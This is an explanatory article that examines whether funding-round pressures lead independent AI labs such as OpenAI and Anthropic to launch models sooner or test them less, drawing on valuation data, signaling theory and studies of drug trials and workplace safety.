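# Do funding rounds push independent AI labs to release models sooner?

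## How do independent AI labs raise money, and what is the claim about releases?

An independent AI lab is a company that develops AI models and pays for its research with outside investment and its own revenue rather than a parent company's profits. The two largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Building such models takes enormous computing power, and both companies have paid for most of their growth by selling new shares to investors, usually at a much higher price than in the previous sale. A lab that will soon need to sell shares again has an obvious reason to impress investors. The claim is that this pressure makes labs launch models sooner, or test them less, than they otherwise would.

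A lab inside a large company does not have to prepare for such sales. Google DeepMind gets its budget from its parent, Alphabet, and Nvidia pays for its models with the money it makes on chips. Lazzaro (2024), in *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*, contrasts Nvidia with the start-up Character.AI, which stopped building large models because they had become "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget".

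### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The share price is based on the pre-money valuation, which is what the two sides agree the whole company is worth before the investment. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, which is the figure news reports usually quote.

Suppose a lab has 90 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $9 billion, so each share costs $100. To raise $1 billion, the lab creates and sells 10 million new shares. It now has 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of $10 billion, and the new investors own 10%. A founder with 18 million shares owned 20% of the lab before the round and owns 18% after it. This fall in existing holders' share of the company is called dilution. The founder has lost no money so far, because the lab has an extra $1 billion in the bank and the 18 million shares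 are still worth $1.8 billion.

The price of the next round matters much more. If investors pay $200 a share, the lab can raise another $1 billion by creating 5 million shares, and the founder's stake falls to 17.1%, worth $3.6 billion. If investors pay $50, the lab has to create 20 million shares, and the founder's stake falls to 15%, worth $900 million. A round priced lower than the one before is called a down round. Employees who hold shares lose in the same proportion, and Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months*, lists difficulty keeping and hiring staff as one consequence of a falling valuation.

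On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Subtracting the new money gives a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, and the new shares came to about 6.7% of the company. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, so the round brought in $50 billion of new commitments.

Comparing one post-money valuation with the next overstates the rise in share price, because the later figure includes the cash raised in that round. OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) gave a post-money valuation of $157 billion, and its *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) gave one of $300 billion six months later. Fortune (2025) called this almost double, but the $300 billion included $40 billion of new money. The pre-money valuation was $260 billion, about 66% above the earlier figure, and the share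 price rose by roughly that much if the number of shares changed little between the rounds.

A round can fall short of a company's hopes without being a down round. In autumn 2026, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion, according to investors who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). That was still far above its valuation in March.

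### Secondary sales, run-rate revenue and runway

Some of the best-known valuations come from deals that brought the lab no money. In a secondary sale, existing holders, often employees, sell shares they already own and receive the proceeds. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation of October 2025 came from such a sale. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, reported that current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock, out of more than $10 billion that the company had allowed them to sell. OpenAI happened to raise the same amount in its round a year earlier, but that money went to the company. In a stock listing, both the company and existing holders can sell shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, states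 that the company will receive nothing from shares sold by existing holders.

A lab has less reason to time a launch before a secondary sale than before a funding round, because a secondary sale raises no money for the lab. The launch may still benefit staff who are selling shares, and a high sale price gives the lab a useful starting point when it negotiates its next round.

Revenue figures need similar care because labs often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The usual method, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. By this method, the $2 billion a month that OpenAI (2026) reported on 31 March comes to $24 billion a year. Willison (2026) also notes that Anthropic regularly includes a run rate in its funding announcements. Anthropic's formula is slightly different, according to a Reuters Breakingviews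 description that he quotes. The company multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds its monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12.

An extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. If a new model draws in customers who want to try it, the run rate jumps before anyone knows whether they will stay. This gives a lab that is about to raise money a second reason to release a model first, even if its investors look only at revenue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue has kept growing over longer periods. Anthropic (2025) reported in September that it was over $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of that year. Anthropic (2026) reported $14 billion in February, and by May the figure had passed $47 billion.

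Runway is the time a company can operate before its cash runs out. A lab with $1.2 billion in the bank that spends $100 million a month more than it earns has a runway of twelve months, and as its cash runs down, it becomes harder to refuse a poor price. But some labs raise money when they aren't running short. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of Anthropic's S-1 filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the company had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. A lab in that position raises money for what it plans to build, and could probably delay a round for some months if it had to.

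### How far valuations have risen

In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion. Twenty months later it listed on the Nasdaq at a share price about 41% above that of its May 2026 round, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table gives the main steps for both labs, with post-money valuations unless otherwise noted.

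| Lab and date | Money raised | Valuation | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing) | $107.3 billion, including sales by co-founders | about $1.5 trillion, counting shares the company may still have to issue | Stanciuc |
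| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 (secondary sale) | none for the company; $6.6 billion for staff | $500 billion | Ghaffary |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $11 billion so far, of up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion; pre- or post-money not specified | Reuters |

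Anthropic's post-money valuation grew almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. The gaps between its rounds also shrank, from about six months to five and then to three and a half. At that pace, a lab is always within a few months of its last round or its next one.

### The claim in three links

Release pressure is any force that makes a lab launch earlier, or test less, than it otherwise would. A rival's launch can produce it, and so can impatient customers. The releases that matter most here are flagship releases, in which a lab launches its new leading model to customers. For funding rounds to put pressure on those releases, three things have to be true:

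1. A round needs fresh evidence of progress.
2. A launch is the evidence investors want.
3. The need for a launch moves its date forward, or cuts the testing before it.

If any of these is false for a given funding round, that round did not lead the lab to release the model sooner, even if the two dates are close together.

Investors do not always require new evidence of progress. Tom Biegala of the investment firm Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that in the boom of 2021 start-ups raised round after round without real technical or commercial progress, and that the appearance of momentum was often enough. He thinks the AI rounds of 2025 were different. Max Altman of Saga Ventures said a company can raise as much capital as possible so that the best funds do not back its competitors. This motive does not depend on having news, so a lab strong enough to act on it could raise money as easily between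 model releases as after one.

The best evidence on this point comes from a few contracts that make payment depend on a result, because they show what the investor was waiting for. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Secures USD 6.6 Bn in Funding* reported that one investor in the 2024 round got an option to add $1 billion if OpenAI reached a revenue target. Rounds that closed when the lab had nothing new to show would be evidence against the claim.

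These contracts support the claim that labs need to show progress, but they give less support to the claim that progress has to mean a launch. OpenAI could meet Amazon's terms by listing its shares, or reach a revenue target by selling more of an existing model. A lab can also give investors evidence of progress by showing them an unfinished model in private, without changing the public launch date.

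Labs' funding announcements give mixed evidence. Anthropic noted in March 2025 that its round followed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in February 2026 it highlighted Claude Opus 4.6, released the week before. But in its September 2025 announcement, it cited revenue and customer numbers and named no new model. I would not put much weight on any of these texts, because the companies wrote them for the public after the deals were done. Large rounds also take time to negotiate. OpenAI's March 2026 financing had been under negotiation for months, so many investors may have decided well before a launch in the final week. We would learn far more from knowing what investors asked to see before they committed, and whether the price changed after a strong or weak model.

 

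The hardest part of the claim to establish is that a round changed a launch date, because this depends on what the lab would have done without the round. If a model comes out a week before a funding announcement, the lab may have hurried the model to help the round. It may equally have finished the model on its own schedule and held the round until then, in which case it didn't cut testing short. A rival's launch a few days earlier could also explain the date. Internal schedules showing the planned date and the reason for changing it would separate these explanations, as would accounts from people who took part in the decision. Cases in which a lab held back a finished model while raising money are evidence against the claim. Labs inside large companies offer a rough comparison because they have no rounds to prepare for. If they release as often and test as briefly as independent labs, competition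 is the more likely cause.

### Launching early, testing less and announcing ahead

A lab can launch early without testing less, by releasing a smaller improvement than it had planned and still running every safety test on it. If training overruns and the lab keeps its original release date, it may cut testing to make up the lost weeks. Only records of how long the testers had and what they skipped would reveal this, because the model would still come out on schedule.

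A lab can also announce a model before launching it, which gives investors something to look forward to while customers wait for access. On 28 May 2026, the day it announced its funding, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, just over a month after Opus 4.7, and said it expected to bring its more capable Mythos-class models to all customers "in the coming weeks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). Until then it had given Mythos only to selected users, because the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws could help hackers, and it had said that a wider release would wait for better safeguards.

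The Mythos announcement created a public expectation about timing, although it did not itself shorten any test. A lab that has told investors and customers that a release is weeks away will find it more awkward to take months if the safeguards are late.

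## Why would a startup show off progress before each funding round?

A startup shows off progress before a funding round because its investors can stop funding it, and because the price they offer depends on the progress they can see. Economists developed this reasoning from the 1970s onwards while studying job applicants, listed companies and venture-backed firms. They used models to explain how a founder can gain from a well-timed launch and why investors may learn nothing from it. Studies of drug companies and factories have measured how firms behave under comparable pressure, and the results are only partly consistent with the claim that funding rounds push AI labs to release models sooner.

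### Paying in stages

In staged financing, investors fund a company in steps and decide on each step after seeing how the company used the last one. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, an analysis of the Silicon Valley startup GO Corporation, defines the practice as investing only enough for the founder to reach the next milestone. Sahlman (1990), in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations*, describes the stock-purchase agreement behind such deals, which sets the amount and timing of the investment, the investors' right to information and the structure of the board.

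Suppose a project needs $10 million for a first year of research and another $90 million to finish. It has an even chance of working, and it pays $150 million if it works. An investor who provides the full $100 million at the start gets back $75 million on average, a loss of $25 million. An investor who provides $10 million at first, and adds the $90 million a year later only if the research has gone well, spends $55 million on average for the same return, a gain of $20 million. The investment is worth making only because the investor can stop after the first year. Dahiya and Ray (2012) make this argument formally in *Staged investments in entrepreneurial financing*. In their model, staging lets investors drop ventures with low early returns, and it is efficient to put more money into the later rounds.

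Under the same arrangement, a disappointing first year can end the company. The founder therefore has much to gain from a result that looks good, even if it reflects little real progress.

Investors know this, and they check more often where it is harder to see what a founder is doing. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) found, in a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms, that investors monitored firms more often in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and market values far above the accounting value of their assets. *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) also found that investors farther from a company tend to use more rounds, with less time between them and less money in each.

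By Gompers's measures, investors have reason to monitor an AI lab closely, since it spends heavily on research and they value it far above its physical assets. The gaps between Anthropic's rounds shrank, which seems consistent with close monitoring, but the rounds also grew rapidly. Investors who want to monitor a company closely also keep each payment small, as Tian's distant investors did, so eagerness to invest explains the growth more naturally than distrust does.

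Staging also creates a risk that a promising company will fail between two payments because investors have stopped buying new shares. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show that investors can guard against this by giving more money up front, but that this makes their option to stop less valuable. Staging works because investors can threaten to stop funding a company, and a lab that has already raised enough cash for several years has largely escaped that threat.

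The contract also affects what a founder wants to show investors. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, examined 464 financing rounds in 290 German firms. Some contracts promised later money if the company reached a stated milestone, as the contingent tranches in some AI deals do. Others left the next payment to a new negotiation, and some mixed the two. A founder with a milestone contract knows what to aim for, but one who has to negotiate again must guess what will impress investors, and a public launch is a reasonable guess.

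### Window dressing and a possible remedy

Window dressing means improving short-term results to win the next payment, at the expense of long-term value. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) showed that it follows directly from the investor's option to abandon a project. Because a weak interim result may lead the investor to close the company, the founder spends effort on improving that result.

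Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. If the company does very well, the founder would rather repay a fixed loan and keep the remaining profit, while the investor would rather convert and take a share of it. Inflating results still makes the investor less likely to close the company, but it also makes the investor more likely to convert, which costs the founder money. A well-designed contract can balance the two effects. *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), an earlier version of the argument, argues that the founder always manipulates the result under a plain mixture of debt and shares.

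An ordinary sale of new shares has no such restraint, because better results raise the share price and so reduce dilution. So even companies that no investor would abandon are tempted to show off progress before a round. OpenAI and Anthropic were at little risk of closing in 2026, but both could still gain from a higher share price.

### When an action works as a signal

Investors can't observe how good a lab's technology will be in two years, and the lab has reason to exaggerate. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how an action can be more convincing than a claim. He defined a signal as something visible that its sender can change, such as an applicant's education. A signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to acquire it.

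In his example, some applicants will produce 1 for an employer and others 2. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs a less productive person 1 and a more productive person 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant would net 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 by studying, so they don't study and take the wage of 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by studying, so they study. Employers then find that educated workers do produce 2, so they have no reason to change their offer.

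This outcome can be wasteful. Any required level of education between 1 and 2 sorts applicants equally well, so a higher requirement only adds to the cost of education. If the two groups are the same size and nobody can use education as a signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With signaling, even the productive applicants end up with less than that after paying for their education.

Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone signals and employers learn nothing. Suppose employers pay 1.5 to people with at least 0.4 units of education and assume that anyone with less will produce only 1. All applicants then study, because anyone who doesn't would be paid only 1. Launching before every funding round could become a similar habit, in which investors learn little from a launch but would worry if there weren't one.

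Unlike education in Spence's theory, a model launch is direct evidence of quality as well as a costly action, because customers can use the model and investors can look at its test scores and sales. This makes it risky for a weak lab to launch a bad model.

### An example with strong and weak labs

Suppose half of labs are strong and half are weak, and investors can't tell them apart. A lab's owners gain 100 if investors price it as strong rather than weak. A strong lab has a good model nearly ready, so launching it before the round costs only 30. A weak lab would have to pull people off other work and spend heavily to get a presentable model out in time, which would cost 130.

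A strong lab that launches gains 100 and pays 30, for a net gain of 70. A weak lab would pay 130 to gain the same 100, so it doesn't launch. Investors who see a launch can correctly conclude that the lab is strong.

Suppose a weak lab can reduce its cost to 80 by skipping safety tests without investors knowing. If a launch still brought 100, every weak lab would launch and make a profit of 20. But half the launching labs would then be weak, so investors would pay only 50 for a launch and each weak lab would lose 30. In equilibrium, only some weak labs launch, just enough that investors pay exactly 80 for a launch and weak labs break even.

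Investors pay in proportion to the chance that a launching lab is strong, so for a launch to be worth 80 out of 100, that chance has to be 0.8. Let x be the share of weak labs that launch. All the strong labs launch, and they make up half the total, so:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5x) = 0.8

This simplifies to 1 + x = 1.25, so x = 0.25, which means a quarter of the weak labs launch. Out of 200 labs, 100 strong ones and 25 weak ones launch, so 100 of the 125 labs that launch, or 80%, are strong.

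This leaves each strong lab with 50 instead of 70, a combined loss of 2,000. The 25 weak labs spend the same 2,000 on their launches and end up no better off than if they had stayed out. They also release 25 models to the public after skipping safety tests. The table shows what happens as launching becomes cheaper for a weak lab.

| Weak lab's cost of launching | Share of weak labs that launch | Value of a launch | Strong lab's gain after costs | Weak lab's gain after costs |
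|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | none | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 80 | a quarter | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | two-thirds | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | all | 50 | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, every lab launches and investors learn nothing. If no lab launched, investors would pay the average price for all of them, and each lab would gain 50. Both groups would prefer that, but a lab that skips its launch while the others go ahead looks weak and gets nothing.

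If investors could check the tests, the result in the first row would return, because a launch with full testing still costs a weak lab 130. Investors have a financial reason to want such checks, since they are overpaying for the weak labs they mistake for strong ones.

### Why companies inflate results that fool nobody

A company has a reason to window-dress its results even when professional investors know about the practice and discount it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows this with a model in which every manager inflates short-term results, investors correctly allow for it, and the managers keep doing it.

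Investors in the model use a company's current earnings to predict its future ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by cutting back on looking after clients, and outsiders can't see them do it. Suppose investors expect every company to inflate its earnings by $5 million, and so subtract $5 million from whatever it reports. If a manager reports honestly, investors still subtract the $5 million, and the company looks worse than it is. If investors stopped subtracting it, every manager would inflate earnings to raise the share price. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is individually best and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

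How far managers go depends on the weight they put on today's share price (w) and on how strongly investors revise their forecasts when current earnings change (a). With an interest rate of r, managers keep moving earnings forward until the last extra dollar this year costs the following number of dollars next year:

(1 + r) / (1 − w) × (1 + w × a / r)

If r is 10% and managers don't care about today's price (w is zero), they stop when an extra dollar costs $1.10, the ordinary return on a dollar. If w is 0.1 and a is 0.2, they continue until it costs about $1.47. Investors see through the inflation, but the company has still given up good investments.

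A funding round raises w, the weight a company puts on its current share price, because the company has to sell new shares. A company with plenty of cash can ignore its share price for a while. Stein adds that knowing about a future share sale is enough to make managers inflate short-term results. This is the closest result in this literature to the claim about AI labs, and it implies that the pressure should ease as a lab's reserves grow.

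Stein thought startups faced less pressure to inflate current earnings than mature companies did. When a firm's main product doesn't exist yet, its current earnings reveal little about its future, so investors give them little weight and the firm gains little by inflating them. He reports a joke among analysts of high-tech startups that they don't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". AI labs escape pressure on their profits for the same reason. But Stein's reasoning applies to anything investors extrapolate from. If they treat a lab's run-rate revenue or its newest model as a guide to the next five years, the lab will want to improve those in time for the round.

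Managers in the model also sacrifice only what outsiders can't easily see. Stein expected spending on buildings and equipment to be fairly safe from cuts, because it appears clearly in the accounts. An AI lab's contracts for computing power are also visible, and investors often welcome them, but people outside the company can hardly see three more weeks of safety testing.

The economist Michael Jensen defended pressure from investors, in an argument that Stein discusses at length. Jensen argued that this pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money, and that their complaints about it are self-serving. He also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which suggests that markets reward long-term plans. Stein replies that managers under pressure approve only unusually profitable projects, so investors welcome the ones they hear about.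 They never hear about the good but less profitable projects that managers reject. Jensen's argument about discipline still partly applies to AI labs, because a deadline may cut unnecessary delay as well as useful tests, and an outsider would struggle to tell which it had cut.

### Drug companies that pressed on with weak drugs

Drug development can be used to check some of this, because companies have to decide whether a drug is good enough to take forward, and later trials show whether they were right. New cancer drugs go through three phases of trials on patients. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety, Phase II tests safety and whether the drug works, and Phase III tests both again on up to several thousand people.

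Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies ran 139 of these trials, and early-stage firms ran the other 96. The early-stage firms had revenue of no more than $30 million a year and often only one or two drugs in development. Guedj and Scharfstein split these firms by whether they held more than $30 million in cash.

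| | Mature companies | Early-stage firms with little cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Overall, early-stage firms moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II, but only 13.6% of those went on to Phase III. Their drugs also did worse in Phase II trials, where tumours shrank in about 6% of patients, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Among drugs that reached Phase II within two years, US regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage firms and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

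Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with a single product were reluctant to give it up because they would lose their position or the value of their expertise, while a mature company could drop a poor drug and move on to the next. They also considered whether early-stage firms chose bolder projects, which would fail more often but earn more when they worked. But adjusting for how new each drug was and the size of its market barely changed the gap in Phase II entry between early-stage and mature companies, and the few drugs that early-stage firms brought to market sold less than those of mature companies.

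Skill may account for some of the difference. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* analysed more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994 and found that established companies were more innovative than newer biotech firms, even after adjusting for which compounds each company chose to test.

The study's figures on cash make it hard to use as evidence that funding rounds rush products forward. If firms pushed weak drugs forward to impress investors before raising money, those with the least cash should have done so most often. Instead, the firms with more cash took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that a firm without cash has to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, and outsiders refuse to fund a poor drug. If they are right, the need to raise money stopped weak drugs from going forward.

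The study excludes 65 drugs from private firms, the companies that most resemble AI labs. Many of these firms probably had venture capital. Guedj and Scharfstein thought that venture investors' practice of paying in stages should weed out weak drugs, but that investors who hope to take a company public soon might want its trials to move forward even if the drugs look weak.

### Injuries when money is short or a target is close

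Workplace safety has more in common with safety testing. A company pays for training and maintenance now and has fewer accidents over the following years. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries at a given workplace were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher.

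A badly run company might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- In 2004 the US temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave some of them a windfall.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with large debts falling due had to find the cash elsewhere.
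- Changes in the oil price altered how much money oil companies had to spend on their other businesses.

In each case, injuries fell at workplaces whose owners gained cash, or rose where the owners lost it, compared with similar workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow moved the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison covers only 150 affected workplaces from 19 companies, and injury trends in the two groups of the credit comparison already differed before the crisis. But the three results together are harder to explain away, because the changes in cash affected different companies at different times.

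This is good evidence that companies cut safety when they run short of money. It applies less to a lab that has years of cash and wants a higher price, because that lab could pay for the tests. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studied a closer case, companies trying to meet stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. It focused on companies that matched the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such companies often adjust their results to meet the forecast.

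Caskey and Ozel studied more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts and 3.69 at the rest. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the increase at roughly 12% after adjusting for other differences. Employees at the companies that narrowly met forecasts produced more per person, and injuries were higher where these companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

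The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put out of reach. These patterns support Caskey and Ozel's reading, because pressure to meet forecasts should cause fewer injuries where someone else is checking or where injuries cost the employer more. But the study has no outside event comparable to the tax holiday or the credit freeze. It also groups companies that strained to meet their forecasts and narrowly missed with those not suspected of straining, which blurs the comparison.

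Attention from investors can protect workers too. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak and unions were rare. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. UCLA Anderson Review describes research from 2020 in which safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies, possibly because the new owners wanted a clean record to show buyers at the next sale. Preparing for a deal may therefore improve safety, provided the buyers check it.

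### How much of this applies to AI labs?

The factory studies support the third step in the argument about labs, that financial pressure can reduce safety work that outsiders don't see. Like factory training and maintenance, testing an AI model takes staff time before a deadline and has benefits that are hard to measure, the same features that made the factory work easy to cut. AI also has rough counterparts to the protections factory workers had, such as independent testers, legal liability and government customers who ask about safety, but it is unknown whether they work as well for AI models.

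The size of these effects, such as a 12% rise in factory injuries, is no basis for estimating how many days of testing an AI lab would skip. A listed company can't move the end of its quarter, but a private lab with cash in the bank can often delay its funding round until the model is ready. An early-stage drug firm may close if its only drug fails, while a large AI lab has another model coming. Labs also have reasons to rush besides investors. In formal models of races between labs, the labs skip tests even without funding rounds.

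Labs also meet their investors far more often than Spence's job applicants meet employers. Spence limited his analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to try to build a reputation for honesty. In 2026, Anthropic went back to investors after three and a half months. By then the earlier investors could see whether customers had kept using the previously launched model, and they would have remembered a disappointing launch. This should discourage hurried launches, although frequent rounds also mean that a lab can rarely ignore its valuation for long.

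Owners and investors also lose money if a poorly tested model causes a public failure. In the worked example, suppose that skipping tests creates a 10% chance of a failure that costs the lab's owners 200. This adds an expected cost of 20 to the weak lab's 80, for a total of 100. A launch can't be worth more than that, so the lab no longer gains from launching. Existing owners would bear most of such a loss unless they sold their shares before the failure. After Anthropic's May 2026 round, for example, earlier holders still owned about 93% of the company and would bear that share of any later fall in its value.

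This restraint sometimes fails. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies short of cash let injuries rise, even though their owners seem to have lost money as a result: a rise of one standard deviation in a company's injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in its value. Much of the harm from an AI failure could also fall on people with no stake in the lab, such as the victims of a hacker who used its model. If the lab's owners expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, their expected cost in the example would fall from 20 to 2, and the weak lab could again gain by launching without the tests.

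## What does a lab lose by raising money before its next model is ready?

A lab that raises money before its next model is ready may have to sell shares at a lower price, and so give up more of the company for the same cash. A 20% lower price can cost a young lab's owners about 6% of their stake. It would have cost Anthropic's owners under 2% in May 2026, but that is still almost $15 billion. A delayed model also brings in less revenue while computing bills continue to fall due, whether or not the lab is raising money.

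### What a lower price costs the owners

If a lab raises an amount M at a pre-money valuation of P, the new investors receive M / (P + M) of the company. In Anthropic's May 2026 round, investors put in $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion and received 6.7%. If the valuation had been 20% lower, or $720 billion, they would have received 8.3%. A young company that raises $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $300 million sells 25%, or 29.4% if its valuation is 20% lower.

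Suppose the lab really is worth P, and investors mark it down by a fraction d only because they haven't seen the new model. Writing m for the size of the round divided by P, the earlier holders lose this fraction of their stake's value:

d × m / (1 − d + m)

The table applies this to a 20% markdown. The pre-money figure for OpenAI's March 2026 round comes from GeekWire.

| Round | Share sold | Share sold at a price 20% lower | Loss to earlier holders |
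|---|---|---|---|
| Young company, $100 million on $300 million | 25.0% | 29.4% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI, $122 billion on $730 billion | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.5% |
| Anthropic, $65 billion on $900 billion | 6.7% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The loss would be about $18 million for the young company's owners, $25 billion for OpenAI's and $14.9 billion for Anthropic's. OpenAI's owners would lose more than Anthropic's because OpenAI was selling about twice as large a share of the company.

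The percentage loss shrinks as a lab's valuation grows relative to the amount it raises. Anthropic's valuation has grown enormously, but so have its rounds. In its four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026, it sold 5.7%, 7.1%, 7.9% and 6.7% of the company. Not counting shares issued to staff or lenders, these sales together cut an early holder's share by about a quarter, as much as the young company gives up in one sale.

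A 20% markdown is an assumption, but investors have revised their views of Anthropic by about that much. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, some were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion in late October 2026, 15% to 25% below the $2 trillion discussed earlier. Anthropic had just reported slower growth, which Mowshowitz links partly to several months in which its models compared poorly with rivals'. Being three months away from releasing a good model should lower a lab's valuation by less than that, at least among investors who know the model is coming.

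The formula also assumes that the investors undervalue the lab. If the next model turns out badly, the lower price was right, and owners who sold shares at the higher price would have gained at the new investors' expense. The lab loses by raising early only when it knows something good that it can't prove. A private preview for investors would remove much of that loss.

Anthropic's deal with Google shows how costly it can be to sell shares early. On 24 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Google agreed to invest $10 billion at Anthropic's February valuation of $350 billion before new money. Five weeks later, other investors bought shares at a valuation of $900 billion. At that price, Google's shares were worth roughly $23 billion, assuming Anthropic had issued few others in between. Anthropic's earlier shareholders would have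 been about $13 billion better off if Google had paid the May price. That is almost as much as they would have lost if the whole May round had been priced 20% lower. Google also promised computing capacity, so Anthropic received more than the share price reflects. But when a lab's share price is rising this quickly, its owners can gain a great deal by postponing a sale, which also gives the researchers more time.

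### What the formula leaves out

Labs pay staff partly in shares, so raising money at a low share price also makes hiring more expensive. To promise a new researcher shares worth $1 million, a lab has to hand over 10,000 shares at $100 each, or 12,500 at $80. It has to keep giving new hires more shares until the next round resets the price.

A down round, in which a company sells stock for less than earlier investors paid, does further damage. Many venture contracts then give those investors extra shares, which dilutes founders and employees. Recruits and business customers may also take the lower price as a sign that the lab is in trouble, which can cost it revenue on top of the dilution.

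In May 2026, Anthropic was far from having to raise money at a lower valuation than in its previous round. A pre-money valuation of $720 billion would still have been almost twice its February valuation. The risk is greater for a lab whose value has barely risen since its last round, because an ordinary disappointment could push its valuation below the earlier one.

### How much revenue does a three-month delay cost?

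In May 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $47 billion, or $11.75 billion over three months. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a fixed percentage from the day it launched. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would lose if the launch came three months late. The last column shows the markdown in the May round that would have cost earlier shareholders the same amount.

| Assumed increase in revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in three months | Markdown with the same cost |
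|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 10% | $1.2 billion | 1.9% |
| 25% | $2.9 billion | 4.6% |
| 50% | $5.9 billion | 8.9% |

Whether the markdown or the lost revenue is larger depends almost entirely on how much investors mark the company down. Suppose a new model would add 10% to revenue, and investors mark the company down by 10% because they haven't seen it. The markdown costs existing shareholders $6.7 billion, more than five times the lost revenue. If investors understand that the model is only three months away and mark the company down by 1%, the lost revenue is larger.

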